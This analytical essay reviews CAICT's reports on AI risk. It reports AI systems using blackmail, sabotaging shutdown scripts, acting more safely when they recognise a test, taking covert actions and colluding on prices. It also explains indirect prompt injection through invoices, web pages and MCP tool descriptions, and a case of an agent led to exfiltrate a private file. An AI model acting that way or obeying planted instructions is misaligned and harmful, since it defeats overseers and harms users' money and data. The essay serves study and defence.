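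CAICT also classifies the blackmail case as "strategic deception", but this label is wrong because a blackmailer has to tell the victim exactly what he knows and wants.

Anthropic had published a broader study, *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), well before CAICT's report came out. In it, Lynch, Wright and colleagues put 16 models from several developers into a similar scenario. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash used blackmail in 96% of runs, and DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, did so in 79%. The researchers knew of no such case in real use.

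CAICT's passage on shutdown and blackmail names only American models and omits the DeepSeek result, which is strange for a Chinese institute. A Chinese company could easily conclude that the problem is limited to American models. Including the DeepSeek result would have corrected that impression and made the passage more useful to its intended readers.

*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), by Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, raises a fair objection to this whole line of research. It compares the work with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language, when researchers read too much into striking anecdotes. It argues that studies of scheming models often lack proper control conditions and describe the output in terms of wishes and intentions. A model given an elaborate story with a secret, a deadline and a single way out may continue it the way fiction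 usually does.

I don't think this disposes of the result.

If an agent has access to a mailbox and sends the email, it matters little to the engineer whether the agent wanted anything, but that question is a good reason to distrust the percentages.

### Models that behave better in tests

CAICT also writes that frontier models may develop an awareness of "actively evading tests", which would affect how far its other findings can be trusted. It says that models with strong reasoning and memory deliberately behave more safely during a test and return to less safe behaviour in real environments, especially reasoning models with 32 to 671 billion parameters and agents with memory.

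The source is *Evaluation Faking* (2025), by Fan, Zhang and colleagues at Fudan University. While running ordinary safety tests on a reasoning model, they noticed that it sometimes wrote in its reasoning that it was probably being tested, and then gave a safer answer. They then ran standard safety benchmarks on a range of models, used a second system to search the models' reasoning for such remarks, and compared the safety scores.

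Reasoning models recognised that they were being tested 16% more often than other models. The effect grew with size between 32 and 671 billion parameters, and was negligible in smaller models. Giving a model a simple memory made it 2.3 times as likely to recognise that it was being tested and raised its safety score by 19%.

This is CAICT's only experiment that compares models of different sizes, so it is the only one directly relevant to the argument from emergence, which it gives some support. But CAICT overstates the result when it says that the models relapse in real environments. Fan and colleagues compared answers to benchmark questions and did not observe the models working for real users. A lower score when a model doesn't mention a test makes a relapse plausible, but confirming it would require measuring the models' behaviour in real use.

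CAICT adds that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 tended to hide their purposes in some extreme scenarios and even tried to evade evaluation. It gives no separate source for this. The Fudan study is almost certainly not the source for the claim about Opus 4.1, because the study first appeared in May 2025 and Anthropic released that model in August.

Other research supports the general concern. In *Agentic Misalignment*, Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in 55.1% of runs when it wrote that the situation was real, and in 6.5% when it wrote that it was being tested. Lynch and colleagues didn't assign these beliefs at random, so something else about the runs may explain part of the gap. But the comparison suggests that an obviously artificial test can make a model look safer than it is, which is the opposite of what critics of such scenarios usually assume.

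Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) had the same difficulty when they tried to remove the behaviour through training. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, a joint project of OpenAI and the evaluation company Apollo Research, they taught o3 to reason about rules against covert action before it answered. The rate of covert actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the trained model also mentioned more often that it was being tested, and the researchers found that this awareness reduced covert actions. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear outside tests.

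This result is awkward for CAICT, which runs a large test programme of its own. If models answer more safely when a question looks like a test, a benchmark of recognisable test questions will overstate their safety. CAICT recommends special tests of autonomy that try to avoid this problem, but it doesn't discuss what the finding means for the scores it has already collected.

### Systems that surpass humans

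CAICT mentions superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities, in one sentence after describing these experiments. It writes that research on superintelligence is moving from theory to early practice, and that scientists issued a statement about it in October 2025. According to CAICT's summary, the scientists said that the turning point brings enormous potential risks as well as a breakthrough in intelligence.

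CAICT's summary is very mild and doesn't mention that the *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025), which the Future of Life Institute organised, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. The prohibition would last until there is broad scientific consensus that superintelligence can be developed safely and controllably, and strong public support.

The last paragraph of the report returns to the subject. CAICT predicts that in the distant future AI will be more than a tool and become an actor that adapts by itself and develops its own strategies. It may surpass human intelligence and even become self-aware, and it is highly uncertain whether its behaviour would agree with humanity's core interests. In response, CAICT proposes research on "safety by design", flexible governance that involves government, companies and the public, and closer international cooperation.

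At the end of the industry survey, CAICT similarly expects several uncertain "singularities" on the way to general AI, and says that safety work should hold a physical bottom line and prevent loss of control. It doesn't say what that bottom line would be.

This material takes up little space. In the Governance Report, which has 44 numbered pages, the experiments and the sentence on superintelligence share a passage on pages 12 and 13, and the closing paragraph runs from page 43 to page 44. Finance, health care, transport, energy and telecoms together take up about seven pages. Even in the outlook, CAICT first discusses labels for AI content, explainable decisions, company management and tests for particular industries.

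That choice is defensible in a guide for banks and hospitals, which can't do much about superintelligence but need to know whether a chatbot will make up a drug dose. But CAICT also places systems that pursue their own strategies in the distant future. This is harder to defend, because thirty pages earlier it describes models that sabotaged a shutdown script in 2025. Those models were not superintelligent, and companies could already buy access to them.

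## What goes wrong when a model can use tools?

The models in the shutdown and blackmail tests acted against the people in charge of them. An agent can also do damage without any such conflict if it misreads a document, follows an instruction from the wrong person or runs on badly protected software. CAICT writes mostly about the software, which is a good part of the problem, but it leaves out prompt injection, the best-known attack on agents.

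### How a tool call works

An agent's model uses a tool by writing a text request, which ordinary software turns into an action. Researchers at the security company 360 and Tsinghua University (2025) explain the mechanism in *智能体安全实践报告*, the "Agent Security Practice Report". The developer first tells the model which tools are available, what each one does and what information it needs. When the model's output contains a request, the software extracts it, runs the tool with the values the model filled in, and returns the result to the model, which reads it and continues. OpenAI introduced this method in 2023 as "function calling", and Google, Meta and others followed.

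Take an assistant that reads invoices by e-mail and can make payments. An accountant asks it to pay the day's invoices. Each step of the job has its own weak point:

| What happens | In the example | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The software sends the model the request and the list of tools | "Pay today's invoices", with tools for mail and payments | A tool's description contains a planted instruction |
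| The model chooses a tool and fills in its parameters | A search for today's e-mails | The model picks the wrong tool or a wrong value |
| The software runs the tool | The mail tool opens the mailbox | A flaw in the framework or the tool lets an attacker in |
| The result goes back to the model | The text of an invoice | The text contains an attacker's instruction |
| The model decides on the next call | A payment to the supplier | An earlier error or planted instruction becomes a payment |

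The simplest failure is a mistake by the model, with no attacker involved. Suppose a German supplier writes €1,250 as 1.250,00 and the model misreads it as 125,000. If a chatbot reports this figure, the accountant will probably notice that it is absurd and ignore it. If an assistant enters it into a payment tool, the bank receives a valid order for €125,000. The bank's confirmation then goes back to the model as fact, so the assistant may also update the accounts and tell the supplier that the money is on its way.

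According to 360 and Tsinghua, most agent systems have no effective check at this point and accept whatever the model produces, though they give no count. CAICT links wrong answers to wrong actions most clearly in its passage on energy, which warns that a wrong instruction from a model in coal mining or carbon storage could set off a chain of safety incidents. CAICT's hallucination tests don't show how often this would happen, because they measure wrong answers rather than wrong tool calls.

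### Frameworks that trust local requests

Developers often build agents with a framework, a kit of ready-made parts that connects a model to its tools. CAICT writes that some frameworks trust local requests by default and don't check who sent them, so attackers can use flaws in tool calls to get past permissions. It also says that flaws in agents can let attackers run code remotely. It gives no source or example for this, but 360 and Tsinghua give several examples.

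A framework usually runs a small service on the developer's computer for building and testing agents. Because the service is meant to receive requests only from that computer or the local network, it often has no login. But the developer's web browser runs on the same computer, so if the developer opens a malicious web page, the page can make the browser send requests to the service. Browsers normally stop the page from reading the reply, but they still send the request, which is sometimes enough to cause harm.

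PySpur, a visual toolkit for building agents, accepted requests only from the developer's own machine and required no login. A flaw in how it filled in templates let anyone who could send it a few requests run code. According to 360 and Tsinghua, an attacker could therefore take control of the developer's computer through a web page.

Google's Agent Development Kit was more exposed when the researchers examined it. Its service accepted connections from other devices on the network, although Google's documentation suggested it was for local use, and developers could change this only by editing the source code. It also supported a type of connection that let a malicious page both send the agent requests and read its replies. Google may have changed this since, as such settings are easy to correct.

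This kind of weakness matters when the software runs a tool. In the invoice example, an attacker could order a payment without involving the model, so requiring a login would help but making the model more reliable would not.

### Flawed tools and borrowed code

The tools can be faulty too. Steel Browser, which lets agents operate a web browser, checked the names of files that users uploaded but not the names of files it fetched from a web address. 360 and Tsinghua found that an attacker could use a doctored file name to write a file into another part of the system, and then make the system run code.

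Developers often run tools in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to contain the damage, but sandboxes can have flaws too. OpenManus, a general-purpose agent, started its sandbox with safe settings but then opened a command line inside it with full privileges, which gave an attacker many more ways to break out.

360 and Tsinghua list 21 flaws in software for building and running agents. Eleven let an attacker read or write files at will, and the others include incorrect permissions, unchecked parameters and flaws that let an attacker run code. Security engineers knew about all these types of flaw long before agents existed. 360 sells security products, so it has an interest in finding problems, but outsiders can look up 19 of the 21 flaws in CVE, a public catalogue of software flaws.

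An agent also inherits flaws from other people's code. A framework may use many open-source libraries, which use further libraries, and a flaw in one of them can affect every product that uses it. CAICT calls this software supply chain a main entry point for attackers, because open-source software is open to everyone and complicated to configure. In 2024, Alibaba Cloud, CAICT and their partners named LangChain, LlamaIndex and pandas-ai, three kits for building applications on large models, as software with possible flaws that could let an attacker run code or tamper with a database.

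CAICT's industry survey says that "highly packaged" agent products are speeding up the move towards models that decide and act by themselves. The packaging also makes it hard for companies that buy these products to see which libraries are inside. Even a full list of the libraries wouldn't reveal every flaw. PySpur, for instance, used its template library, Jinja2, unsafely. The library itself wasn't at fault, so a newer version would not necessarily have helped.

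### The open port in Ollama

In its passage on software flaws, CAICT names only one case, Ollama, a program that companies use to run DeepSeek on their own machines. CAICT writes that in this setup Ollama opens port 11434 by default and has no authentication. A port is a numbered channel on which a program listens for requests. According to CAICT, an attacker can connect from outside to obtain sensitive assets, feed in false information or disable the service.

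CAICT takes this from a warning by China's national cybersecurity notification centre (国家网络安全通报中心), as reported by the newspaper *Beijing Daily*. CAICT doesn't report any attack, so the case shows that some users are exposed, but not how many have been harmed.

How much a missing login matters depends on who can reach the port. As 360 and Tsinghua explain, a service that listens on 127.0.0.1 accepts requests only from the machine it runs on, while one that listens on 0.0.0.0 also accepts them from other devices that can reach that machine. Ollama usually defaults to 127.0.0.1, so outsiders normally can't reach the port unless someone changes that setting or runs Ollama in a way that overrides it, such as in a container. CAICT is right about the missing login, but its wording suggests that every new installation is open to the internet.

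The case is a weak example of the dangers of depending on open-source software, because a commercial program with the same settings would be just as exposed. Ollama only runs the model and isn't itself an agent, but the open port matters for an agent that relies on the model to choose its next tool call. If the invoice assistant relied on it this way, an attacker who interfered with the model could influence whom the assistant pays.

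### Prompt injection, direct and indirect

Developers can correct flaws in frameworks and tools, but prompt injection is harder to deal with because it can succeed even when every program works as intended.

In direct injection, the attacker is the person talking to the model. For instance, an employee might tell the invoice assistant to ignore the company's spending limit. The harm depends on the assistant's permissions. If it can make only payments the employee could already make, the employee gains nothing from the trick.

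In indirect injection, the attacker hides instructions in material the assistant reads. Here he sends an invoice that includes, in pale grey type meant for automated readers, a new account number and a false notice that the supplier's bank details have changed. The accountant's request is honest, and the mail tool correctly returns the text of the invoice. The model receives the accountant's request and the attacker's line as one stretch of text and may follow both. If it does, it orders a payment to the attacker's account. The payment tool carries out the order because the assistant has permission to pay, the account exists and the amount is right.

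A keyword filter would probably miss the line, since changed bank details are a normal subject for a business e-mail. Fraudsters try the same trick on human accountants, who can become suspicious and phone the supplier. The assistant will make that call only if someone has built the step into its work.

360 and Tsinghua carried out an indirect injection against Browser Use, software that lets an agent move through websites and fill in forms. Browser Use passed descriptions of a page's contents to the model without filtering them, so the researchers could take over the agent's task by planting instructions in a page. They could make the agent read a private file on the user's computer and send the contents to another website. An attacker wouldn't need to control the whole page, because a comment or an e-mail could carry the instructions.

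The researchers don't say how often the attack succeeded, so their test shows only that it is possible. They say it works because the model can't accurately tell the user's request from an attacker's instruction as it works through many steps. The model then uses the user's permissions to carry out either.

Alibaba Cloud, CAICT and their partners had already described the same problem in 2024, though they wrote about plug-ins, the add-ons through which a model reached outside services, rather than agents. They warned that plug-ins could leak sensitive information, carry injected instructions or let an attacker forge requests from one plug-in to another. To reduce the risk from indirect injection, they recommended asking users to approve actions such as deleting an e-mail.

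The 2025 Governance Report is less clear, although it appeared more than a year later. Its chapter on risks describes jailbreaks but not prompt injection, which comes up only in the chapter on remedies. There, CAICT describes a Microsoft filter against direct and indirect injection and lists the attacks in its own benchmark, but doesn't explain what indirect injection is. CAICT's industry survey does describe the prompt attack on Manus, but that attack only exposed information about the agent itself. A reader of either report could easily miss that an outsider can make an agent act against its user by sending a single e-mail.

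### MCP, the common plug for tools

Before a common standard existed, developers had to connect each model to each tool separately, and code written for one model often didn't suit another. Five assistants and twenty tools could require a hundred connections. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic published in November 2024, standardises how an assistant finds, registers and calls tools. Each assistant and each tool then needs to support the protocol only once, so the same five assistants and twenty tools need twenty-five implementations.

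A tool's provider offers it through a program called an MCP server. The assistant's software contains a client, which connects to the server, gets a description of what the server can do and passes it to the model. In the invoice example, the mailbox and the bank might each have a server.

CAICT presents MCP as an example of companies working together on governance. It lists OpenAI, Google, Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent among the protocol's supporters, and says the protocol is gradually helping the industry form a "secure, standardised" way for systems to interact. A common interface could help with security, because developers can put identity checks and logs in one place. But CAICT doesn't make this argument or mention any weakness in the protocol. It only notes, much later, that a company called Scalekit checks the identity of agents that connect to MCP servers and protects their use of other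 companies' tools.

By the time the report came out in January 2026, researchers had found several problems. 360 and Tsinghua point out that some MCP servers run on the same machine as the assistant, so installing one is no different from running any other program from the internet, and a malicious server can damage the system directly. Servers had no single trusted source and weren't strictly inspected. The researchers say popular directories, such as mcp.so, didn't review what people uploaded. An attacker could therefore offer a server with nearly the same name and description as one the user already had.

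Tool descriptions are also a danger, because the model reads them to decide which tool to use. Suppose the company adds a currency converter to its invoice assistant, and the converter's description includes a sentence about where payments should go. The model may read that sentence even when it has nothing to convert. This is also prompt injection, but it reaches the model before any invoice does, so inspecting incoming mail wouldn't catch it.

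Remote servers have other weaknesses. The user can't control what a remote server sends back, so it can send normal replies at first and slip instructions into them later. If the connection has no encryption or identity check, a third party can read or change the messages. Some servers also had long-known types of flaws in how they handled requests. 360 and Tsinghua add that MCP itself lacked good authentication and permission controls, so outsiders might be able to use a company's private server. These findings are from 2025, and some concern particular servers and directories, which their owners can improve without changing the protocol.

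Ma, Guo and colleagues were also more cautious than CAICT in a 2025 report on the security of AI in the cloud. They write that MCP's approach to security is not yet fully defined, and that a chatbot's security was mainly the responsibility of its model's developers, while an agent's also depends on many outside providers of tools. CAICT is the first of 25 organisations they thank for their help, which suggests that people at CAICT knew of these concerns, although the report is not CAICT's own.

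### How much of this is ordinary software security?

In its risk chapter, CAICT describes the weaknesses of agents mainly as missing logins, broken permissions and flaws that let attackers run code remotely. This approach is useful because such problems usually have a known remedy and someone responsible for applying it, and a company can test whether the remedy works. A bank's existing security team could start fixing them right away. It would be a mistake for the team to focus on hidden goals its agent might have while anyone on the network can give the agent commands.

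The approach works badly for honest errors and for prompt injection. The 2024 Foundation Model Report recommends that plug-ins check the format, type and range of their inputs. Such a check would stop a payment of minus fifty euros, but not a payment to the attacker in the invoice example, because his account number is valid. Software can protect a database from planted commands by keeping commands and data strictly apart, but nobody has yet found an equally reliable way to do this inside a language model.

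Ma and colleagues likewise say that filters on what users type can provide basic protection but struggle to catch an attack during a task, such as one that uses a tool to obtain passwords or other credentials. They add that while an agent is working, companies rely mainly on defences designed for websites, which offer little protection against poisoned or hijacked tools. They give no test results for either claim, but the invoice example shows why both are plausible.

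CAICT says that interaction in natural language greatly increases the number of ways to attack a model, and that the industry has to stop relying on patches. Yet a patch or a better setting would fix the agent flaws it gives as examples.

CAICT's way of sorting risks may be partly responsible. In 2024, CAICT counted software flaws as endogenous. The 2025 Governance Report discusses agent frameworks and Ollama under derivative risk but keeps the unpredictable behaviour of models under endogenous risk. The forged invoice fits neither passage, because the attack needs both a model that can't distinguish whose instruction it is reading and a payment tool that carries out the model's requests.

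## What do the reports say about agents that deal with each other and with other companies' apps?

Unlike the invoice assistant, which used tools its own company had chosen, an agent on a phone works in other companies' apps and may soon have to deal with those companies' agents as well. CAICT and its partners treat this mainly as a question of trust between two parties, meaning whether an agent is what it claims to be and whether it is allowed to do what it asks to do. This approach helps with a single order or payment, but much less when many agents react to one another, even if all of them are genuine.

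### The report on device agents

CAICT presented the device-agent report on 28 July 2025, at a forum it hosted during the World AI Conference in Shanghai. It wrote the report with the research institute Shanghai AI Lab, the Alipay operator Ant Group, and IIFAA, an industry alliance for digital authentication. The report's title is translated as "Terminal Agent Security 2025" in AntTech's *Securing AI Agents on Devices by 2025*, a summary from Ant Group's technology channel, and as "Terminal AI Agent Safety (2025)" in City News Service's *Open-source safety initiatives unveiled as AI agents enter everyday business* (2025). *Anquan* can mean either "security" or "safety". "Terminal" (终端) means a user's device, such as a phone, a pair of smart glasses or a car's control system.

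According to AntTech, the partners argue that as models understand users better and do more for them, the risks extend beyond leaked data. Attackers may also manipulate a model's behaviour, forge an identity or deceive an agent about its surroundings. Smart glasses, for instance, might read a false instruction from a poster. Chang Yongbo, who directs AI work at CAICT's East China branch, described agents as the "next-generation operating system". That comparison is a good reason for caution, because an operating system controls what every other program on the device can access.

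The partners propose three lines of protection. Suppose someone tells a phone agent to order dinner for no more than 100 yuan, and the delivery company has its own agent for taking orders.

The first line of defense protects the individual agent. It includes guardrails, removing harmful material from data, and aligning the underlying model. These measures should stop the phone agent from ordering ten dinners or obeying an instruction hidden in a restaurant review.

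The second line protects the connection between agents: their data, the services they offer each other, their identities and any memory they share. The phone agent has to verify that it has reached the delivery company and not an impostor, and the company has to verify that the order comes from a real customer.

The third line protects the device with a closed area for personal data, called a "privacy sandbox", and secure links between devices. If the customer dictates the order through smart glasses, nobody nearby should be able to alter it on its way to the phone.

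This division is sensible because different companies can work on each line. A model's developer can improve alignment and a phone maker can build a sandbox, but neither can secure the connection alone. AntTech gives no test results for any of the measures, and sharing memory between agents could cause trouble, because a false entry that an attacker plants in one agent can reach the next as trusted information.

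Some of the authors also had a stake in the second line. In April 2025, three months before the report, IIFAA launched Agent Security Link, which builds on protocols such as MCP and protects permissions, data and privacy when agents work together. Its technical lead, Wan Xiaofei, says that no company can build a trustworthy system for devices alone. He is right at least about identity, because proof of identity only works if the other side recognises it.

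### When an agent reads the screen

A phone agent can order dinner in two ways. It can send the order through an interface that the delivery company built for other software, where the company decides what outsiders can see and do. Or it can use the app as a person would, by reading the screen, finding the button that adds a dish to the basket, pressing it and reading the screen again. The second method works with almost any app and doesn't require the owner's agreement.

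Frost & Sullivan's *侵入式Agent产业治理白皮书* (2026), a consultancy's white paper on governing what it calls "invasive agents", covers the second method. It says these agents can read sensitive information without authorisation and carry out sensitive operations across several apps. Google has built a framework for such cross-app work into Android with its Gemini models. Frost & Sullivan's example of harm is OpenClaw, an open-source agent that obtained high-level permissions, took over software on users' computers and acted without asking them to confirm, which caused some users to lose data.

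Phones normally keep apps apart. A delivery app can't look inside a banking app, so a flaw in one does limited damage to the other. The permission problem arises because an agent that can read the whole screen and press any button bypasses this separation. A single permission from the user can give the agent access that would otherwise require dozens. The agent may even be able to read the one-time code that a bank sends by text message to check that a person is present.

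Privacy is hard to protect because the screen also shows other people's information. If a friend's message appears while the agent is ordering, the agent may read it without the friend's consent. The risk depends heavily on whether the phone processes the image of the screen itself or sends it to a company's servers.

The app's owner has a different complaint, which is that agents can reduce its income. A delivery company earns money from advertisements and from how it ranks restaurants, but an agent ignores the advertisements and may override the ranking. Frost & Sullivan points out that control over users' choices moves from the app to the phone's operating system. The owner also has to deal with the customer if the agent orders the wrong meal, even though it didn't build the agent or agree to let it use the app.

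A good reply to this is that the account belongs to the customer. The customer could hand the phone to a relative and ask them to order, and the delivery company would have no grounds to object. If app owners could ban agents at will, the largest apps could keep out every agent but their own. The reply is weaker for payments and private messages, where one mistake is expensive or affects someone else, and weaker still if the agent collects an app's prices and reviews for another business.

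In the 2025 Governance Report, CAICT recognises both sides but doesn't choose between them. It proposes an assessment of how well an agent protects the lawful rights of users, of the apps it calls on and of others affected. The assessment would cover three things, which might lead to questions like these in the dinner example:

| What CAICT would assess | A question for the user | A question for the app's owner |
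|---|---|---|
| Lawful collection and processing of data | Does the agent store the messages it sees? | Does it copy prices and reviews for other uses? |
| Safe use of system permissions | Can it open the banking app during an order for dinner? | Can it press a button meant to prove that a person is present? |
| Transparency of the agent's decisions | Why did it choose this restaurant? | Did someone pay for it to prefer a rival app? |

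CAICT adds that companies should keep revising the criteria as uses change. The idea is sound, and unusual in recognising that an app's owner has interests of its own. But CAICT doesn't say whether the owner may refuse an agent that the user has authorised, which is the hardest part. It also doesn't say who should carry out the assessment. A phone maker that assesses its own agent has a reason to be lenient. Tencent and Alibaba, which CAICT thanks in the same report, own some of the apps that would be most useful to agents, so they have a reason to be strict.

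This question will become more important. In the foreword to a March 2026 blue book on smart devices, CAICT writes that AI devices have reached large-scale commercial use and that people are moving from using them as tools to working with them as partners. In its industry survey, CAICT welcomes common protocols for agents because they lower the barriers around closed applications. Some of those barriers are commercial, and customers would be glad to lose them, but others protect customers' money and messages.

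### How an agent could prove who it is

The delivery company's agent has two things to check: which agent it is dealing with, and whether that agent really acts for the customer. Websites and banks already solve similar problems with digital signatures, and agents could use the same method:

1. The phone agent's maker gives it a private key, which stays secret on the phone, and a matching public key. A body that both sides trust signs a certificate stating that the public key belongs to this agent.
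2. The delivery company's agent sends a random number. The phone agent signs it with the private key, and the other side checks the signature against the public key. An impostor can't reuse an old reply, because the number is new each time.
3. The customer signs a mandate: this agent may order food, for up to 100 yuan, until eight o'clock this evening.
4. The delivery company's agent compares the order with the mandate, refuses anything outside it, and keeps both as a record.

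The device-agent report has four requirements for trusted interaction, which AntTech lists as connection, authentication, intent and authorisation. An encrypted channel would cover connection, steps 1 and 2 would cover authentication, and steps 3 and 4 would cover authorisation.

It is much harder to verify that an agent is doing what its user intended. If a hidden instruction in a review makes the phone agent order a 95-yuan meal from the attacker's restaurant, the order passes every check, because the certificate is genuine, the signature is correct and the price is within the mandate. The signature proves only which agent sent the message, so it can't show whether the agent understood its user. Showing the user the final order would probably expose the fraud, but it would also make the agent less convenient.

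Delegation adds another difficulty, because the delivery company's agent may pass part of the job to a courier firm's agent, which has never dealt with the customer. The courier agent's mandate should then be no wider than the delivery agent's. If the customer allowed 100 yuan for the whole order, the courier's agent must not be able to spend another 100. Someone also needs a way to cancel every mandate in the chain when the customer changes their mind.

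In the Governance Report, CAICT says identity checks should establish that whoever operates a model is real, unique and legitimate. Uniqueness is a strange requirement for software, because the same agent may run in thousands of copies. A certificate could identify the product, the copy on one phone or a single task. CAICT doesn't discuss this choice, but each option has a drawback. If the certificate identifies only the product, the delivery company can't block one hijacked phone without blocking all of them. Companies could use a certificate for each copy to follow a customer from app to app.

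CAICT's examples are also at an early stage. One is OpenAI's verification of organisations, which developers must complete before using its most advanced models. This identifies the company behind an account, but not the agent it builds. The other example, Scalekit's identity checks for MCP connections, is more relevant. CAICT doesn't say how a user would sign or withdraw a mandate.

The industry survey treats agents' identities as a way for agents to find one another. CAICT describes A2A, a protocol for communication between agents, in which each agent publishes an "Agent Card" that describes its abilities in a form other software can read. Agents built with different frameworks can use the cards to find suitable partners automatically. CAICT also lists Chinese protocols, including ANP, from an open-source community of the same name, and ACP, from a group called AgentUnion.

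A card is helpful because it describes what its owner claims to do, but somebody else has to confirm the claim. An attacker could also plant an instruction in a card, just as in an MCP tool description. If the delivery company and the phone maker choose different protocols, they still need a certificate that both accept.

International standards could help with that. CAICT cites a workshop that the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for telecoms, held in July 2025 during its AI for Good summit in Geneva. Study Group 17, the ITU's standards group for security, organised the workshop, and the topics included securing agents and managing their identities. The group is well suited to the subject because it also maintains X.509, the certificate format that secure websites use.

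However, a workshop produces only discussion, and companies need a standard to build to. China is well placed to propose a standard. CAICT says that China has led 47 published ITU standards on AI and is leading work on another 63. The areas it lists for them are chip testing, software frameworks, engineering platforms, large models and important applications, but not agent identity.

### Collusion, coordinated attacks and cascades

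Identity and permission checks cover one agent or one exchange between two agents. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) studied larger groups in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation. They sort failures into miscoordination (agents with compatible goals get in each other's way), conflict, and collusion (agents cooperate against other people's interests). They also warn of attacks by swarms of agents and of security failures that spread from one agent to the next.

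Pricing agents can collude without a secret agreement. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) let language models set prices in a simulated market. The models settled on prices above the competitive level, although nobody had told them to collude. The effect may be weaker in a real market, which has more sellers and is less predictable. But proof of identity would not prevent it. If two delivery companies' pricing agents can recognise each other reliably and share a memory, keeping prices high may become easier.

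In a coordinated attack, several agents divide up a job that one agent might refuse. For example, one collects the names of a bank's employees, another writes an e-mail about a new holiday policy, and a third builds a login page. Each request looks harmless, so a guardrail that checks only one of them is unlikely to block it. The attacker may also spread the requests across models from different companies, and then no developer sees the whole plan.

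A cascade can start without an attacker. Suppose an airline's agent announces by mistake that an evening flight has been cancelled. Of the 180 passengers, 120 have agents that manage their travel. Within seconds these agents give up the passengers' seats and search for alternatives. The next flight has 40 free places, so 40 agents take them and the other 80 book trains and hotel rooms. The hotels' pricing agents detect the demand and raise room rates. Ten minutes later the airline corrects its mistake, but by then its flight has 120 empty seats, and many of the passengers have paid for rooms they didn't need.

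Every agent in this example had a valid identity, stayed within its permissions and tried to help its user. The message was false, but it did come from the airline. Either a short delay before any agent could give up a seat or a limit on how many cancellations the airline accepts per minute would have prevented most of the damage. Both are rules for the whole group, so improving any single agent wouldn't put them in place.

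Agents that run on the same model may also fail in the same way. In *Agent Smith*, Gu, Zheng and colleagues (2024) simulated up to a million agents that talked to each other in pairs, and placed a doctored image in the memory of one of them. The image spread from agent to agent until almost all of them behaved harmfully. The simulation used one model and very regular conversations, so it is weak evidence of how fast a real outbreak would spread. But it shows why "trusted memory sharing" needs more than a check on who is sharing.

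Neither the 2025 Governance Report nor the industry survey covers any of these three risks. CAICT's warning about chains of incidents in coal mining is about wrong output from a single model. Its grading scheme for finance comes somewhat closer because it counts market disturbance as a risk factor, but it grades each use separately. AntTech's summary of the device-agent report doesn't mention the three risks either, but it is short and could easily have left them out.

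The omission is odd because CAICT is enthusiastic in the survey about agents that work together. It lists tools for building such groups, including CrewAI and Microsoft's AutoGen, and expects their growing use to increase demand for large models. The mine scheduling platform it praises uses several agents to make decisions together, and is moving towards "lights-out" scheduling with no people involved.

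In a mine, for example, one agent might send more trucks through a tunnel while another reduces the ventilation there to save power. Each decision could satisfy the safety rules for traffic or for air, but the two together could still be dangerous. CAICT recommends checking such systems against a library of safety rules, which would catch this problem only if someone had written a rule about the combination.

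One likely reason for the gap is that CAICT wrote the Governance Report for individual companies, which can repair their own agents but not a whole market. Yet CAICT is one of the few bodies that could work on the wider problem, because it brings competitors together and helps write their standards. It complains that information about flaws and incidents is scattered among companies, with no common platform for sharing it. After the false cancellation, the airline, the phone makers and the hotels would each find mostly valid requests in their own records, and none of them could work out alone what had happened that evening.

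## What does CAICT advise companies to do?

Each company whose agent reacted to the false cancellation could have limited what that agent did without asking, though none could have stopped the chain alone. Most of CAICT's advice is about setting such limits. The 2024 Risk Report gives a procedure for deciding which risks to tackle first, but little technical detail. The 2025 Governance Report lists many measures without ranking them by priority, so a company needs both reports.

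### The 2024 procedure

Before companies look at any particular risk, CAICT advises them to set up a team with one person in charge and specialists in law and security, write down the duties of everyone who designs, builds or tests the system, and draw up an emergency plan. They should also vet their suppliers of software, hardware and data, and agree by contract who is responsible for what. For an agent, the contracts may matter most. The invoice assistant might use a model from one company, a mail tool from another and an interface from a bank, and each of them could blame the others for a wrong payment. CAICT also recommends lectures and internal events to build a culture of good governance, though these won't prevent a wrong payment.

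Next, the company identifies its endogenous and derivative risks. A red team imitates real attackers, while a blue team defends the system and searches the training data for poisoned material. CAICT admits that tests miss many attacks because new methods keep appearing. For this reason, it also recommends constant monitoring and help from people who know the industry. For example, an accountant would probably think of forged bank details before a software engineer did.

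The company then assesses each risk by estimating the potential loss, which includes money, reputation, compensation and legal penalties, as well as harm to society. The simplest method is to multiply the probability of an event by the damage it would cause. If an assistant sends €20,000 to the wrong account once every four years, the expected loss is €5,000 a year. Such averages can mislead, because a company may survive twenty small losses but not one large loss of the same total. CAICT also names more advanced methods, such as simulating how the effects of an incident spread through social networks, but gives no worked examples of them.

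To set priorities, the company compares the severity of each risk with the level that the company, the people affected and society would accept. A risk far above that level has high priority, one at about that level has medium priority, and one far below it has low priority. These categories leave out risks that are only somewhat too high, which are probably the ones people inside a company argue about most often.

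A bigger problem is that the acceptable level of risk is so flexible. According to CAICT, it depends on laws, industry standards and ethics, but also on the company's own technology, organisation and resources. A company with a weak security team could therefore call a risk acceptable because it can't do much about it. CAICT is right that nobody can remove every risk, or should try to, but it gives no minimum standard, so the outcome depends on the level each company chooses.

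Finally, the company chooses a response:

- It can avoid a high-priority risk by postponing or cancelling the system, if the possible harm is large and the company can't reduce it soon.
- It can reduce a risk when cheap measures make the event less likely or less damaging.
- It can share a risk through insurance, if the loss would be mainly financial and the harm to society small.
- It can accept a low-priority risk and keep watching it.

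After taking these measures, the company assesses the remaining risk, compares it again with the acceptable level and decides whether the system is ready for that use. Neither report gives a clearer rule for when a company can stop adding measures.

### The 2025 framework

CAICT calls its 2025 framework "two horizontals, three verticals" (两横三纵). The horizontals are management and technology, and the verticals are the development of a model, its deployment in a system and its use. Together they form a grid:

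| Stage | Management | Technology |
|---|---|---|
| Development | Define the model's purpose and the risks the company won't take; assess its impact at the start and after major changes | Screen the data; train the model to be safe; test it with attacks and for hallucination and deception |
| Deployment | Run sensitive systems on the company's own machines; test settings, added data and guardrails before launch | Close unneeded ports; grant minimum permissions; audit the code; install guardrails |
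| Use | Build risk checks into daily work; complete official assessments and filings; label AI content | Control access; check identities; add watermarks; detect fakes; monitor the system |

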